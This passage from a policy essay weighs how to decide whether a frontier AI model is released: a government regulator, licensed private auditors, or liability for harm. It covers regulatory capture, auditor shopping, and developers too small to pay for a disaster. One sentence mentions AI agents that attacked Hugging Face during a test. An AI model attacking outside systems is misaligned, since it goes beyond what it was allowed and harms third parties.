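The main weakness of a regulator is capture, in which the agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Its staff may hope for jobs at the companies, depend on them for information, or answer to politicians who want the model released. Even the FAA sometimes gave in to Boeing over the 737 MAX. Like any reviewer with a veto, a regulator can also be too cautious. Giving it the decision would therefore remove the company's financial motive but introduce other motives.

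A regulator would also be slow if it lacked expert staff. If it had needed three months for each model, it would still have been reviewing GPT-6 when GPT-6.2 was ready. Supporters may reply that slowing releases is the purpose of a regulator, but one that only approved releases would have had no chance to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they did so during a test.

### Licensed private auditors

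Private auditors could pay specialists what AI companies pay them, and learn from examining several developers' models. The government would supervise a few auditors instead of every model, as it already does in accounting. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after Enron collapsed. The board registers firms that audit public companies, sets standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes violations, according to NTIA's *Financial Assurance*. Its inspections check auditors' work, as the rechecks in Gujarat did.

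But a developer that chooses its auditor can shop for a lenient one. Suppose Heron is dangerous and each of five licensed auditors has an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the company can sound out all five before hiring one, it has about a 41% chance of finding at least one who would clear the model, even if nobody takes a bribe. Illinois requires the company to publish a report once it has received one, but the act doesn't require it to reveal whom it consulted first or whether it dismissed an auditor halfway through.

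*AI Gatekeepers* (2026), a paper on the private organisations that check AI systems, proposes accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies, which European governments authorise to check products such as medical devices. It also proposes that companies set up something like an audit committee to deal with the reviewers. The committee could keep the product lead out of the choice of reviewer, but its members would still belong to the company under review.

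Anthropic has proposed stronger terms for publication. Under the policy framework it released with Amodei's essay, evaluators would protect confidential information but could otherwise publish nearly everything, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. Anthropic doesn't yet give this freedom to the evaluators in its own lowest tier.

### Making companies pay for harm

Supporters of liability would let developers release models without permission and make them pay for the damage. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused, the decision that best served its own interests would also best serve everyone else's. The people who know the model best would still decide whether to release it, and no official would have to work out in advance what counts as safe.

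Illinois and New York don't let victims sue for a breach of their AI laws, as Wilson Sonsini points out, and leave enforcement to the state. But the Illinois act preserves people's rights under other laws, so a victim could still sue a developer for negligence if those laws allowed it. She would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused her loss, which could be very hard if a criminal had used several models and left few records.

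Liability also fails when the harm is more than the company can pay. For example, a hypothetical developer worth $10 billion faces a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It wouldn't spend $50 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent 20 times that much expected harm. Compulsory insurance could help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could pay for this one either.

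The threat of a lawsuit also does little to change the minds of managers who sincerely believe Heron is harmless, and they may have sold their shares by the time a court decides who should pay.

Liability is most useful for harms that a company can afford to pay for and a court can trace to it. For potential disasters, somebody outside the company needs the power to say no beforehand. That person could get some of the evidence from licensed auditors. Illinois could improve its audits before they begin in 2028 without creating a new regulator. It could choose each developer's auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms and have a second firm recheck some of the findings.
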